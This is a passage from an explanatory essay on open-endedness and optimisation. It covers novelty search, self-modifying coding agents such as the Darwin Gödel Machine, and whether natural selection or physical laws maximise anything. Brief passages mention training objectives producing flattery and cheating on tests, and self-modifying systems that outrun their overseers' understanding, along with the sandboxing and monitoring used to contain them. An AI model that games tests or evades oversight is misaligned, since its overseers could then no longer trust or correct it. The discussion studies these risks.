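Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define an open-ended system as one whose outputs are both novel and learnable to some observer. The observer has a model that predicts future outputs, and we measure how wrong its predictions are. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the expected error about output number *T* after the observer has seen the first *t* outputs. The two conditions are:

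- Novelty: for any *t* and any later *T*, there is some *T*′ after *T* with ℓ(*t*, *T*′) > ℓ(*t*, *T*).
- Learnability: if *t* < *t*′ < *T*, then ℓ(*t*′, *T*) < ℓ(*t*, *T*).

One of their examples is a student who reads the papers of another laboratory in order. Her errors might look like this:

| Papers read | Error about paper 10 | Error about paper 20 | Error about paper 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
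| 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 6 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 9 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The errors increase along each row, so later papers are harder to predict from what she knows now. They decrease down each column, so reading more improves her predictions. If both patterns continue, the laboratory is open-ended for her.

Random noise fails this test. Television static is unpredictable in one sense, but it isn't novel, because once the observer has learned that every pattern is equally likely, later static is no harder to predict than earlier static. If somebody keeps switching to arbitrary new channels, each one may be a surprise, but earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next, so the sequence isn't learnable.

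Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended, even though it plays only one game, because it kept finding ways to win that surprised experts as its training continued, and people improved by studying its games. Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. An oracle that already knew perfect play would never find the policies of AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, novel, and an average player would eventually be unable to learn from them. An open-ended system can also leave strategies unexplored. Other researchers found some that beat versions of AlphaZero and were simple enough for amateurs to learn.

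AlphaGo is open-ended by this definition even though it had a fixed objective, which was to win. The definition covers what a system produces and who is observing it, but not how the system works.

Human technology seems to pass this test so far. An engineer in 1800 could have predicted a better steam engine more easily than a radio, and a radio more easily than a microchip. Each invention she learned about would have made the later ones less surprising. Hughes and colleagues point out that this depends on people being able to compress knowledge into a form that our collective memory can hold. For example, someone who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with the rest of calculus, even if she once read a lot of it.

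A strictly open-ended system has to keep producing novelty for ever, which no record of the past can show. Hughes and colleagues therefore also call a system open-ended up to a certain time. For example, AdA, an agent that trains on a space of 25 billion possible tasks, stops producing much that is new after about a month. They classify language models trained on a fixed collection of text as not open-ended, because an observer who had learned to model the text would find nothing new in the output. But they add that developers periodically retrain these models on new data, including the models' own conversations, so the collection isn't really fixed.

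### Walkers, obstacle courses and programs that rewrite themselves

POET, a 2019 system that Stanley and Lehman helped to design, creates its own tasks. It pairs simulated walkers with obstacle courses and makes small random changes to the courses. It trains each walker on its own course, occasionally tests walkers on one another's courses, and moves those that do well. According to Hughes and colleagues, some walkers eventually crossed courses that direct training on the same course couldn't solve. POET still uses scores at every stage, since each walker trains to do well on its course and POET rejects courses that are too easy or too hard. But no single score covers the whole process, because the courses keep changing. POET can't produce new challenges once the walkers can cross every course that its generator can describe.

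Other systems apply the idea to programs that change themselves. A Gödel machine, proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber, would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change would help. Nobody can find such proofs for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system starts with one programming agent, made up of a language model and a short program that gives it tools. The model's weights never change. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent examines records of its own performance, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

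After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks in the test, up from 20%. In a separate run, the score on another set of programming tasks, Polyglot, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned, for example, to edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and to make several attempts and choose the best. The system did worse without the archive or when the original agent made all the changes. The score fell twice along the series of versions that led to the best SWE-bench agent, so a search that always built on the current best would have missed that path.

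The benchmark score has a large role all the same. An agent's chance of being a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of children it already has. A simplified version of the rule is

weight = score ÷ (1 + number of children)

An agent that scores 50% and has nine children then gets a weight of 0.05. One that scores 20% and has no children gets 0.2, so the system picks it four times as often. This keeps weaker agents in use, but no step measures how novel an agent is. The objective is still to score well on programming tasks, but the system doesn't always try to improve the current best agent.

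The Darwin Gödel Machine also relies on its task, programming, being the skill it needs to rewrite itself. Getting better at writing poetry would not make an agent better at rewriting itself. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore give the program two parts, one that does the task and one that rewrites both parts, including itself. They tested it on programming, reviewing papers, designing rewards for robots and grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. On Polyglot it improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine, although it was not designed for programming. It also developed ways to remember earlier attempts and track its performance. Agents that had evolved on paper reviews and robotics were then good at producing mathematics graders, and nearly all of this benefit came from the part that does the rewriting.

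People still fixed the benchmarks, the underlying language models and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't yet establish unlimited or self-accelerating improvement. Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) use a similar design in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* to produce programs that learn to tune optimisation methods. They call the process open-ended, but it chooses parents partly by score, runs for 100 rounds in the main experiments and outputs the best program found. In this research, "open-ended" mostly describes how widely a system searches for a high score.

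### Programs that copy themselves without a score

Some simulations have no score. In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built in the early 1990s, programs that copy themselves compete for resources on a virtual computer. Some evolved into parasites that used their neighbours' copying instructions, and others then evolved resistance. Lehman and Stanley note that Tierra and similar worlds struggle to keep producing anything new. Ray wrote the first self-copying program himself, so Tierra doesn't show how copying could begin.

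*Computational Life* (2024), by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, describes a simulation that starts with random strings of 64 bytes. It repeatedly picks two strings, joins them end to end, runs the result as a program that can overwrite its own bytes, and then separates the two halves. At first very little happens, but in many runs a string eventually appears that copies itself over its partner, and its copies soon take over most of the pool. This can happen even without random mutation.

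The simulation never scores a string or compares it with a target. Once copying starts, we can rank strings by how many copies they leave, but the copies spread without anyone calculating this ranking. The programming language matters, since the researchers saw no self-copying programs arise in SUBLEQ, a very simple language. The result is strong evidence that something that looks designed for copying can arise without an objective, but weaker evidence that people could solve their own problems this way, because the strings only became good at copying themselves.

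### Whether novelty is just another objective

A sceptic might say that novelty search only replaces one objective with another. In each generation it scores every robot and copies those with the highest scores, so it has an objective function and a set of candidates. Lehman and Stanley themselves write that the method "explicitly maximizes novelty".

They could reply that novelty search specifies no end state and that its measure keeps changing, so no place in the maze is best for the whole run. The robot that reached (5, 4) had a novelty of 19. Once the archive contains (5, 4) and (5, 5), another robot that reaches (5, 4) has squared distances of 0 and 1 from its nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 0.5.

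The sceptic can answer that the rule never changes if we count the archive as one of its inputs. Alice solved her problem with the two doors in the same way, by adding Bob's earlier action to the state. Lehman and Stanley stated the rule in advance, and it is much shorter than the history of a run, so it isn't empty like the function that a rock maximises. Anyone who knows the rule and the archive can predict which robots the program will copy next.

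However, maximising something at each step doesn't mean maximising anything over the whole run. A tourist who always travels to the town furthest from every town she has visited may spend most of the month on trains and see fewer towns than someone who chooses closer ones. Similarly, novelty search makes the most novel choice available at each step, without planning for the most novelty in the long run.

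In an enclosed maze, novelty search may still have something like an end state. With a fixed threshold, the archive eventually contains robots from every reachable area, and few new robots are different enough to be added. If somebody deleted half of the archive, the search would probably refill it. This is close to an optimising system in Flint's sense, with full coverage of the maze as its target. Without outer walls, the robots can always go further, so there is no such target. So whether the search has an end state depends on the space as well as on the rule.

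The sceptic seems right that novelty search optimises at each step. But this does not contradict Lehman and Stanley's practical claim that a search can reach a goal without measuring progress towards it.

### Agents that choose their own goals

*Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) describes a harder case, in which an agent chooses its own goals. The agent picks a state, gets a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise, and learns to reach it through ordinary reinforcement learning. A higher-order function scores the goals. Gershman calls this a subjective function because it depends on the agent's own condition, such as what it currently expects.

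His main example is expected prediction error. A prediction error is how much better things turn out than the agent expected. The function adds up the errors that the agent will meet on the way to a goal, counting later ones for less. Each intermediate estimate appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, leaving

score of a goal = true value − agent's estimate of the value

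The true value is the reward the agent would really get on average if it pursued the goal, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose a robot has three possible goals:

| Goal | True value | Robot's estimate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door it has opened a hundred times | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Climb a flight of stairs | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Jump over the house | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot chooses the stairs. As it learns to climb them, its estimate rises towards 0.6 and the stairs' score falls towards 0, so it moves on to something else. An agent that always chose the goal with the most reward would open the door for ever. Gershman also argues that the function is hard to cheat, because if the robot made everything rewarding, it would soon expect the reward and the errors would vanish.

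The robot doesn't know the true value of climbing the stairs. If it did, it would already have corrected its estimate. It therefore needs another way to predict which goals will turn out better than it expects.

Gershman's evidence includes the finding that people often prefer payments that rise over time, even when the total is lower. This fits his account because a rising series keeps producing good surprises, but it doesn't show that people choose goals by this function.

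The case is hard because somebody gave the robot the function that selected the goal of climbing stairs, but not the goal itself. Gershman concedes that any agent of this kind can be redescribed as an ordinary one with a single reward if its current goal and internal condition are treated as part of the state, as the reward hypothesis would lead us to expect. He prefers the two-level description because he thinks people work that way, and because an agent has a much smaller problem to solve when its goal is fixed. So the robot has no fixed goal in the everyday sense, but it has a fixed objective function. A designer who knows only that function can predict that the robot will look for things it can learn, but not whether it will learn to climb stairs or pick locks.

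### The case for giving up objectives

In *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, Zare (2026) rejects top-down objectives more completely than the other researchers in this section. He argues that a training score is always a stand-in for what people want, and that this causes false statements, flattery and cheating on tests, which can't be fully fixed. He proposes an "OMEGA shift" from optimising systems to cultivating them. A researcher would design an environment in which many small units compete for a limited supply of computational energy. Units that process information efficiently would persist and others would dissolve, without a loss function, gradient or human grader. He compares the researcher to a forester, who controls the soil and water but doesn't specify each tree.

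Zare's best argument is that biological evolution produced intelligence without anyone specifying an objective. Flattery would also have no obvious way to develop in his units, because nobody's approval would affect their survival. But evolution took billions of years, and Zare's framework is theoretical, so we don't yet know whether it would produce intelligence in a useful time.

Zare also claims that such units couldn't exploit a gap between a score and human intentions. But he admits that the rule for energy is "a designed selection criterion". If a unit found a way to get energy without doing the processing the designer intended, selection would favour it, much as it favoured the parasites in Tierra. Zare could reply that this isn't cheating, because the rule measures survival, not obedience to people. That is true, but the claim then holds only because there is no human intention for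 the score to miss. Anyone who wanted the units to diagnose illnesses would have to make energy depend on correct diagnoses, which would bring back the gap between score and intention.

### Whether a system without a fixed goal is safer

One argument that fixed objectives are dangerous is that strong optimisation exploits the errors in them. A process without a fixed objective has none to get wrong. It is also rewarded less for pushing one quantity to an extreme, because results like those it has already produced soon stop counting as new.

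The argument for a stated goal is that it helps people predict and correct a system. If a delivery robot drives through a flower bed, its owner can guess that it will do so again whenever that is the shortest way, and can change the objective. If the robot searches for novelty instead, she can predict only that it will do something it hasn't done before. Hughes and colleagues warn that open-ended systems often lack a clear objective that anyone could modify, and that they become less predictable by design. A search for novelty also doesn't separate harmful results from useful ones, since an unknown poison is as novel a molecule as an unknown medicine.

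People can add limits, such as rejecting every molecule that a test identifies as toxic. Lehman and Stanley suggest similar minimum requirements for a different reason, because they could keep a search for novelty from wandering through too large a space. But somebody has to write the requirements, and a mistake in the toxicity test would let some poisons through. Such a requirement is still safer than a score with no limit, as with the bridge that has to carry 40 tonnes.

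Hughes and colleagues add that people have to understand a system's outputs to supervise it. By their definition, a system stops being open-ended for people once they can no longer learn from it. It is still just as dangerous, because it can keep acting after its observers have stopped understanding it.

The systems that researchers have built tend to combine both risks. The Darwin Gödel Machine is scored on a benchmark that leaves out much of what people care about, and nobody can forecast the path it follows. Zhang and colleagues warn in their paper on it that repeated self-modification could amplify a flaw over generations and make the code harder to understand. They ran every agent in an isolated environment with a strict time limit, monitored the changes and recorded which agent produced which. They found no sign of harmful behaviour, but the system could change only its own code, and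 its language model stayed fixed.

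## Whether natural selection maximises anything

Zare took evolution as his model for doing without objectives. Many biologists would reply that evolution does have something like an objective, because natural selection maximises fitness. Jonathan Birch's *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* quotes three ecology textbooks that assume this, but it also quotes the geneticist A. W. F. Edwards, who considers it "misleading in general" to describe evolution as a process that tends to increase fitness.

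People who say evolution optimises may mean that organisms look designed, that populations become fitter over time, or that evolution as a whole is heading somewhere. Evidence for one of these claims isn't automatically evidence for the others. For example, an eagle's eye can look well designed even if there are fewer eagles every year.

### Selection, mutation and drift

A gene can exist in several versions, called alleles. Mutation creates new alleles, mostly through copying errors. Natural selection makes alleles more or less common depending on their effects. If an allele makes a beetle harder for birds to see, beetles with that allele will tend to leave more offspring, and the allele will spread. Drift changes how common alleles are by luck. If lightning kills the only three beetles that have the useful allele, the allele disappears. Drift matters most in small populations, just as 20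 coin tosses are more likely than 2,000 to come out 60% heads.

In 1970 George Price published an equation that separates two sources of change in any trait. If *z* is the trait and *w* is an individual's number of offspring, then

change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) ÷ *w̄* + E(*w* × Δ*z*) ÷ *w̄*

*w̄* is the average number of offspring, and Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to have more offspring. Δ*z* is the difference in the trait between a parent and its offspring, and E is the average over all parents.

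Suppose a field has four plants that reproduce without mating. Two are 10 cm tall and have one offspring each, and two are 20 cm tall and have three each. The average height is 15 cm and the average number of offspring is 2. The average of *w* × *z* is 35, so the covariance is 35 − 2 × 15 = 5. Dividing by the average number of offspring gives a rise of 2.5 cm. If every offspring grows 1 cm shorter than its parent, perhaps because of harmful mutations, the last term is −1, and the average height rises by only 1.5 cm.

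Biologists usually call the covariance term "selection", but it also includes the effects of luck, known as drift. If the tall plants had more offspring only because a cow happened to trample the short ones, the covariance would be the same. To separate selection from drift, we have to use each plant's expected number of offspring rather than its actual number.

The equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it holds for every population. For the same reason, it can't show that selection maximises anything. Alan Grafen (2008), in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, writes that such statements on their own have "the arid character of accounting identities". The equation also covers only one generation at a time. To predict the next one, we need to know how many offspring each individual will have in it.

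### A population that can't keep its best genotype

In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured evolution as a landscape. Each point is a possible genetic make-up for the population, and its height is the average fitness of a population with that make-up. On this picture, natural selection moves the population uphill to the nearest peak. This is right in some cases, although the peak may not be where we would expect.

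Most animals have two copies of each gene, one from each parent. Suppose a gene has alleles A and B, and that animals with one of each (AB) have a fitness of 1, while AA animals have 0.9 and BB animals 0.8. If the animals mate at random, selection will settle where two thirds of the alleles are A:

| Genotype | Fitness | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.9 | 4/9 |
| AB | 1 | 4/9 |
| BB | 0.8 | 1/9 |

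At this point neither allele has an advantage. An A allele has a two-in-three chance of being paired with another A and a one-in-three chance of a B, so its average fitness is 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 1 = 0.933. A B allele's average is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.8, which is also 0.933.

This is the highest average fitness that random mating allows. With equal numbers of A and B, for example, it would be 0.925. Yet more than half of the population has a genotype that isn't the best. Sickle-cell anaemia is the textbook example. One copy of the sickle-cell allele protects people against malaria, but two copies cause a serious disease.

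The population can't stay all AB because AB animals don't breed true. If it started with only AB animals, its average fitness would be 1, but a quarter of their offspring would be AA and a quarter BB, so the average would fall to 0.925 in one generation. Selection would then raise it only to 0.933.

### A population that selection makes worse off

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the other player, the defector, gets 5. Suppose these numbers are offspring, each animal meets one other at random, and offspring behave exactly like their single parent. If a share *x* of the animals cooperate, then

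cooperator's offspring = 3*x*  
defector's offspring = 5*x* + 1 × (1 − *x*) = 1 + 4*x*

When 90% of the animals cooperate, a cooperator has 2.7 offspring on average and a defector has 4.6, so the population's average is 0.9 × 2.7 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 2.89. Defectors have more offspring, so they spread. In the next generation only 84% of the animals cooperate, and the average falls to about 2.82. It keeps falling until almost everyone defects and the average is 1, the lowest it can be.

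Selection alone, without mutation or bad luck, takes the population from near the top of the hill to the bottom. This happens because an animal gains by defecting whatever the others do, but its defection harms the animals it meets.

### Fisher's fundamental theorem

The prisoner's dilemma seems to contradict a famous result. In 1930 the British statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher stated what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection, that fitness increases at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. Variance measures how spread out numbers are and can't be negative, so for decades biologists took Fisher to mean that average fitness never falls. Grafen recounts that Warren Ewens interpreted the theorem this way in his 1979 textbook on population genetics and rejected it, but accepted it under a different interpretation in the 2004 edition.

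The modern interpretation, which Price proposed in 1972, is that Fisher's theorem describes only part of the change. In Birch's version for separate generations,

partial change in average fitness = additive genetic variance ÷ average fitness

The additive genetic variance is the part of the variance in fitness that we can explain by giving each allele a fixed effect and adding up the effects. The partial change is how much average fitness would rise if alleles became more or less common but kept the effects they have now.

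In the prisoner's dilemma there are only two types and both breed true, so we can use the ordinary variance, which is 0.9 × 0.1 × (4.6 − 2.7)² ≈ 0.325. Dividing by 2.89 gives a partial change of +0.112. This is indeed how much the average would rise if 84% cooperated and the two types still had 2.7 and 4.6 offspring. But with fewer cooperators to meet, both types do worse, which takes away 0.187:

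0.112 − 0.187 = −0.075

So the theorem holds even when average fitness falls. In his companion article, *Fitness maximization*, Birch compares this to selection pushing the population uphill with one hand and reshaping the landscape with the other, though he warns that the metaphor could mislead. Fisher didn't expect fitness to keep rising. Grafen says in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* that Fisher added terms for a deteriorating environment and for crowding.

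Biologists still dispute whether the partial change is the part that selection causes. Grafen (2018), in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, argues that it is, because how well a defector will do against next year's animals can't affect which animals reproduce this year. Grafen also points out that average fitness can fall when all the animals are equally fit, as on the island of AB animals. Selection can't cause that fall, and the partial change is correctly zero. Birch disagrees because selection often changes the effects of alleles. Defectors do worse next year because selection has made cooperators rarer, so the partial change leaves out a loss that selection caused.

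Grafen seems right about the island and Birch about the prisoner's dilemma. But we don't have to settle what selection causes to know whether a population's mean fitness rises. That depends on the total change, which both accept can be negative.

### Four kinds of maximisation

Birch distinguishes four claims that biologists could be making when they say that selection maximises fitness:

| | Where evolution stops | Which way it moves |
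|---|---|---|
| Average fitness | A population is stable if and only if its average fitness is at a maximum | Selection reliably raises average fitness |
| Individual fitness | A population is stable if and only if every organism has the best available traits | Selection reliably moves the population towards that point |

None of these claims implies any of the others, and the worked cases show some holding where others fail. In the population with alleles A and B, average fitness rises to a maximum, but most members don't have the best available genotype. In the prisoner's dilemma, every animal ends up doing the best it can given what the others do, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium, even though the population's average fitness is at a minimum. So neither average fitness nor individual fitness is maximised in both cases.

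The claims about average fitness hold in simple models with one gene, random mating and fitnesses that don't depend on how common each genotype is. They can fail when two genes interact, even without any social behaviour. In 1964 the statistician P. A. P. Moran built a model in which average fitness falls even though each genotype's fitness is fixed. An allele can spread because it works well in its present combinations, but sexual reproduction then breaks up those combinations.

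Some populations never settle on a stable mix of types. Among side-blotched lizards in California, orange-throated males take territory from blue-throated males, yellow-throated males sneak matings on the orange males' large territories, and blue-throated males guard their mates well against yellow-throated ones. Each type does well when the type it beats is common, so the three take turns being the most common. Each change benefits the type that is spreading, but the gains don't accumulate because the population keeps cycling through the same three types.

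### Formal Darwinism

Grafen thinks average fitness was always the wrong thing to look at. When a biologist says that a hawk's eye is close to optimal, she is comparing it with other eyes a hawk could have, not comparing the gene frequencies of whole populations. So he thinks examples of falling average fitness don't count against her claim.

His project, Formal Darwinism, represents her claim as an optimisation problem for a single organism:

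choose φ from Φ to make *f*(φ) as large as possible

Here Φ is the set of available phenotypes (bodies and behaviours), and *f* is fitness. The idea is to treat the organism as if it were an agent trying to maximise its fitness, though it doesn't need to know anything about this problem. Grafen (2002) proved four links between this problem and the Price equation in *A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program*.

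The links use two conditions. There is no scope for selection if no possible gene would be expected to become more or less common. There is no potential for selection if no available phenotype would spread after appearing in one individual. Suppose that finches can have beaks of 8, 9 or 10 mm and that 9 mm is best. Roughly, the links are:

- If every finch has a 9 mm beak, there is no scope and no potential for selection.
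- If every finch has an 8 mm beak, there is no scope for selection, because the finches are equally fit, but there is potential, because a 9 mm beak would spread.
- If the finches differ in fitness, there is scope for selection, and each gene's frequency changes according to its covariance with fitness.
- If there is no scope and no potential for selection, every finch has a 9 mm beak.

Grafen admits that the simplest of these results are obvious. They are useful because the same *f* applies to every trait and every gene with the same pattern of inheritance. This would explain why an animal's liver, kidneys and brain work together as if they had a common goal, which a model of one gene at a time doesn't explain.

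The proofs assume that there is no mutation, that inheritance is fair and that all individuals face the same kinds of problem. The original version also excluded social behaviour, which Grafen later included by replacing fitness with inclusive fitness. This also counts an animal's effects on its relatives' offspring, with more weight on closer relatives.

### What the links leave out

Birch's main objection is that Grafen's two conditions don't correspond to stability. The island of AB animals meets both conditions, because all the animals are equally fit and nothing better is available, but it isn't stable, because half of the next generation will have a worse genotype. The population with two thirds A is stable but fails the conditions, because some animals are fitter than others and an imaginary gene for being fitter would spread. The links are true in both cases, but a biologist can't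 infer from them that the animals she is studying will have the best available traits. The links are also true of the lizard population that keeps cycling.

In *Fitness maximization*, Birch interprets Grafen more sympathetically, as defining a special kind of equilibrium where every organism is optimal. But the links don't show whether evolution tends to reach such equilibria.

Okasha and Paternotte (2014) similarly argue in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links* that the links would hold even in a world where genetics nearly always prevented the best phenotype from taking over, so the links can't justify ecologists' assumption that it usually does. Grafen called cases like the AB animals exceptional, but Okasha and Paternotte ask how he knows, since interactions between genes are common. They find it plausible that such cases are rare, because research that assumes animals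 are optimal has been successful, but then that success, rather than the links, supports the assumption. They propose instead using the links as axioms that any definition of fitness would have to satisfy.

Sarkar, in *Formal Darwinism*, focuses on cases where fitness depends on which traits are common. He argues that average fitness typically isn't maximised in these cases, and finds it implausible that any closely related quantity is. Orzack, in *A commentary on “The Formal Darwinism Project”*, objects to the whole method, arguing that without data no theory can show how common optimal traits are in nature.

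Grafen had already conceded part of this. In 2008 he wrote that his results don't show when individuals can be expected to be optimal, or even whether they can be, though he thought they suggested populations would often settle near the optimum. In his reply to the critics, *The formal darwinism project in outline* (2014), he admits some overselling and leaves open whether an optimisation problem is the right way to represent design, but emphatically rejects all claims of serious technical error.

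He can partly answer Sarkar by treating the other animals as part of the environment, as two of his colleagues have suggested. The defector is then optimal in a world of defectors. But the best phenotype can change every time the population does, so this doesn't give evolution a fixed target.

Birch suggests looking for conditions under which selection maximises fitness, rather than for a principle that always holds. If we find an animal whose behaviour is close to the best available, we can infer that its ancestors probably met such conditions, and then check whether they did. For example, the biologist Peter Hammerstein compares evolution to a streetcar that makes temporary stops before its final one. The AB population could leave its stop if a rare mutation put both alleles on the same chromosome, because animals with two copies of that chromosome would breed true. Whether this happens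 depends on how often such mutations occur and how long the environment stays the same.

Laboratory bacteria come close to meeting the conditions. Since 1988 Richard Lenski and his colleagues have kept twelve populations of *E. coli*, which reproduce without sex, in the same simple environment. After 50,000 generations the bacteria were still getting better at outgrowing their ancestors. This is good evidence that fitness can keep increasing for a very long time, but few wild populations live in such a constant environment.

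### Traits that selection didn't choose

Darwin's theory explains why organisms look designed without a designer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* points out. But every part of an organism need not be there for a reason. In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin illustrated this with St Mark's Basilica in Venice. Its domes rest on round arches, which leave tapering triangular spaces called spandrels between them. Any dome built on round arches creates these spaces, but the mosaics fit them so well that a visitor might think the architect had wanted triangles.

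Some traits are by-products of selection for something else. Blood is red because haemoglobin is red, and selection favoured haemoglobin because it carries oxygen. Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists tended to divide an animal into traits, invent a purpose for each, and invent another if the first story failed. Their complaint is fair against stories that nobody can test, but weaker against models that predict a number, such as how many eggs a bird should lay, because counting the eggs can show that the prediction is wrong.

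At the level of DNA, much of the change may have nothing to do with improvement. In 1968 the Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura proposed that most of the mutations that spread through whole species make no difference to fitness and spread by drift. Suppose a population has 1,000 copies of a gene and each copy has a chance *u* of a neutral mutation per generation. There are then 1,000 × *u* new mutations each generation, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of eventually replacing all the other copies. The population size cancels out:

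1,000 × *u* × (1 ÷ 1,000) = *u*

Neutral changes in DNA should build up at a steady rate in both large and small populations. Biologists still argue about how much of the change in DNA is neutral, but explaining the neutral part doesn't require an objective function.

Drift can also help a population to improve. *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (2011) describes Wright's idea that a small population stuck on a low peak may drift down through a valley to the foot of a higher one, which it then climbs by selection. Simulated annealing escapes local optima in much the same way, but an engineer adds its randomness on purpose, whereas drift can just as easily leave a population worse off.

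### Evolution as learning

Some researchers think that evolution is better described as learning than as climbing. One connection is exact. Suppose two strains of bacteria are equally common, and one leaves three offspring for every one that the other leaves. In the next generation, the strains make up 75% and 25% of the population. Now suppose you have two equally likely theories, and a new observation is three times as probable under one as under the other. By Bayes' rule, your new probabilities are also 75% and 25%. The formulas match term by term:

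new frequency = old frequency × fitness ÷ average fitness  
new probability = old probability × likelihood ÷ average likelihood

The match between natural selection and learning holds only if offspring are copies of their parents. Selection in the prisoner's dilemma is also an odd sort of learning, because the "evidence" for defection changes as defection spreads. When people learn about the weather, the popularity of a theory doesn't affect the evidence for it.

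In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proves theorems about what evolution could learn. He treats an organism as following a rule, such as making an enzyme only when certain chemicals are present. A type of rule is evolvable if mutation and selection can get close to the ideal rule in a reasonable number of generations, with a population of reasonable size. If each chemical is independently present half the time, the rule "make the enzyme when all of these chemicals are present" is evolvable, but "make it when an odd number of these are present" isn't. A version of the second rule that leaves out one of the right chemicals is correct only half the time, no better than guessing, so selection has nothing to favour until the rule is exactly right. These limits apply to a model in which an ideal rule exists from the start and fitness measures how close the organism is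 to it.

Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry argue in *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016) that evolution can also get better at evolving. If selection repeatedly favours long front legs together with long back legs, it may also favour genes that make both grow together. A later mutation could then lengthen all four legs at once, without any foresight. In computer simulations, networks of genes can store several body plans that selection favoured in the past, much as some neural networks store memories. The mathematics supports the comparison under particular assumptions. Experiments are needed to determine how much this kind of learning has shaped real organisms.

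In *Toward a theory of evolution as multilevel learning* (2022), Vitaly Vanchurin and colleagues describe genomes as slowly changing variables that learn about a quickly changing environment, and they aim to explain replication and natural selection as consequences of learning. But their first principle is that every evolving system has a loss function that it minimises, so they assume that evolution optimises something rather than showing that it does.

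Sometimes we can find such a function. In the prisoner's dilemma, the share of cooperators falls in every generation, although few people would have guessed that evolution would minimise cooperation. If the lizards return exactly to an earlier mix of colours, no function of the mix can have fallen throughout the cycle. Vanchurin and colleagues could let the loss depend on other things too, such as the history of the environment. But unless they could specify the loss independently of what happens, it would explain no more than a function chosen so that a rock maximises it.

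### Whether evolution is heading anywhere

Gould argued that life's apparent progress from single cells to elephants could happen without any drive towards complexity. The first living things were about as simple as living things can be, so later ones could become more complex but hardly any simpler. Even if changes in complexity were completely random, the most complex organism alive would tend to become more complex over time. Many lineages have become simpler, such as tapeworms, which have lost their guts. Most organisms are still microbes.

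Evolution often reaches the same result more than once, which is the best evidence that it has a destination. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved eyes with lenses separately, and dolphins evolved a shape like that of sharks. If life began again, something would probably evolve eyes. But this shows that some problems have few good solutions, not that the whole process has a destination. Species that move into dark caves often lose their eyes again.

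Organisms also change the conditions under which they evolve. More than two billion years ago, bacteria that used sunlight began adding oxygen to the air. Oxygen was poisonous to many of the organisms alive at the time, but animals later came to depend on it. A ranking of organisms by fitness made before the oxygen arrived would no longer have been correct afterwards. In this respect natural selection is more like POET, which keeps changing its own obstacle courses, than like training a network on a fixed loss.

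By Flint's definition, the populations in both worked cases are optimising systems. Any mix of A and B alleles ends at two thirds A, any mix that includes defectors ends with everyone defecting, and either population returns to its end state if disturbed. But in the prisoner's dilemma that end state has the lowest possible average fitness, and we had to calculate what would happen to find it. From the usual statement of natural selection's goal, that it raises average fitness, we would have predicted the opposite.

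Natural selection also has nothing at stake, even if Popper is right that organisms have problems. Extinction is the worst outcome for a species, but it isn't a failure of natural selection, which continues among the remaining species.

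## Whether physical laws optimise

Biologists can't name a quantity that natural selection always increases, but physicists seem to have one that nature always minimises, called the action. A reader once asked Yudkowsky whether this makes nature infinitely intelligent by his measure. The reader couldn't predict the exact paths of several planets pulling on one another, but the planets' actual paths always had a smaller action than the best ones the reader could have suggested, much as a chess champion's moves turn out better than ours. Only one of infinitely many possible paths has the least action, so nature would seem to score infinitely many bits whenever anything moves.

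### The action of a thrown ball

A moving object has kinetic energy, which is half its mass times the square of its speed. A raised object has potential energy, which near the ground is its mass times its height times the strength of gravity. To find the action of a path, we subtract the potential energy from the kinetic energy at every moment and add up the results over the whole journey:

action = ∫ (kinetic energy − potential energy) d*t*

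The principle of least action, in its traditional form, is that an object going from one place to another in a given time takes the path with the smallest action. If no forces act on the object, it moves at a constant speed. A 1 kg puck that slides 10 metres in 2 seconds at a steady 5 metres per second has an action of 25 joule-seconds. If it spent one second at 2 metres per second and the next at 8, the action would be 34.

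Now suppose you throw a 1 kg ball straight up and catch it at the same height 2 seconds later. Let gravity be 10 metres per second per second, and compare paths of the form height = *h* × *t* × (2 − *t*), where *h* is the greatest height. The action works out as 4/3 × (*h*² − 10*h*):

| Greatest height (metres) | Action (joule-seconds) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −28 |
| 5 | −33.3 |
| 7 | −28 |
| 10 | 0 |

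Glick (2023), in *The principle of least action and teleological explanation in physics*, describes the trade-off for a ball thrown upward. Going higher adds potential energy, which lowers the action, but it also takes more kinetic energy, which raises the action. Here the action is lowest when the ball rises 5 metres. Newton's law gives the same height. The ball leaves your hand at 10 metres per second, loses all its speed in one second, and by then has risen 5 metres.

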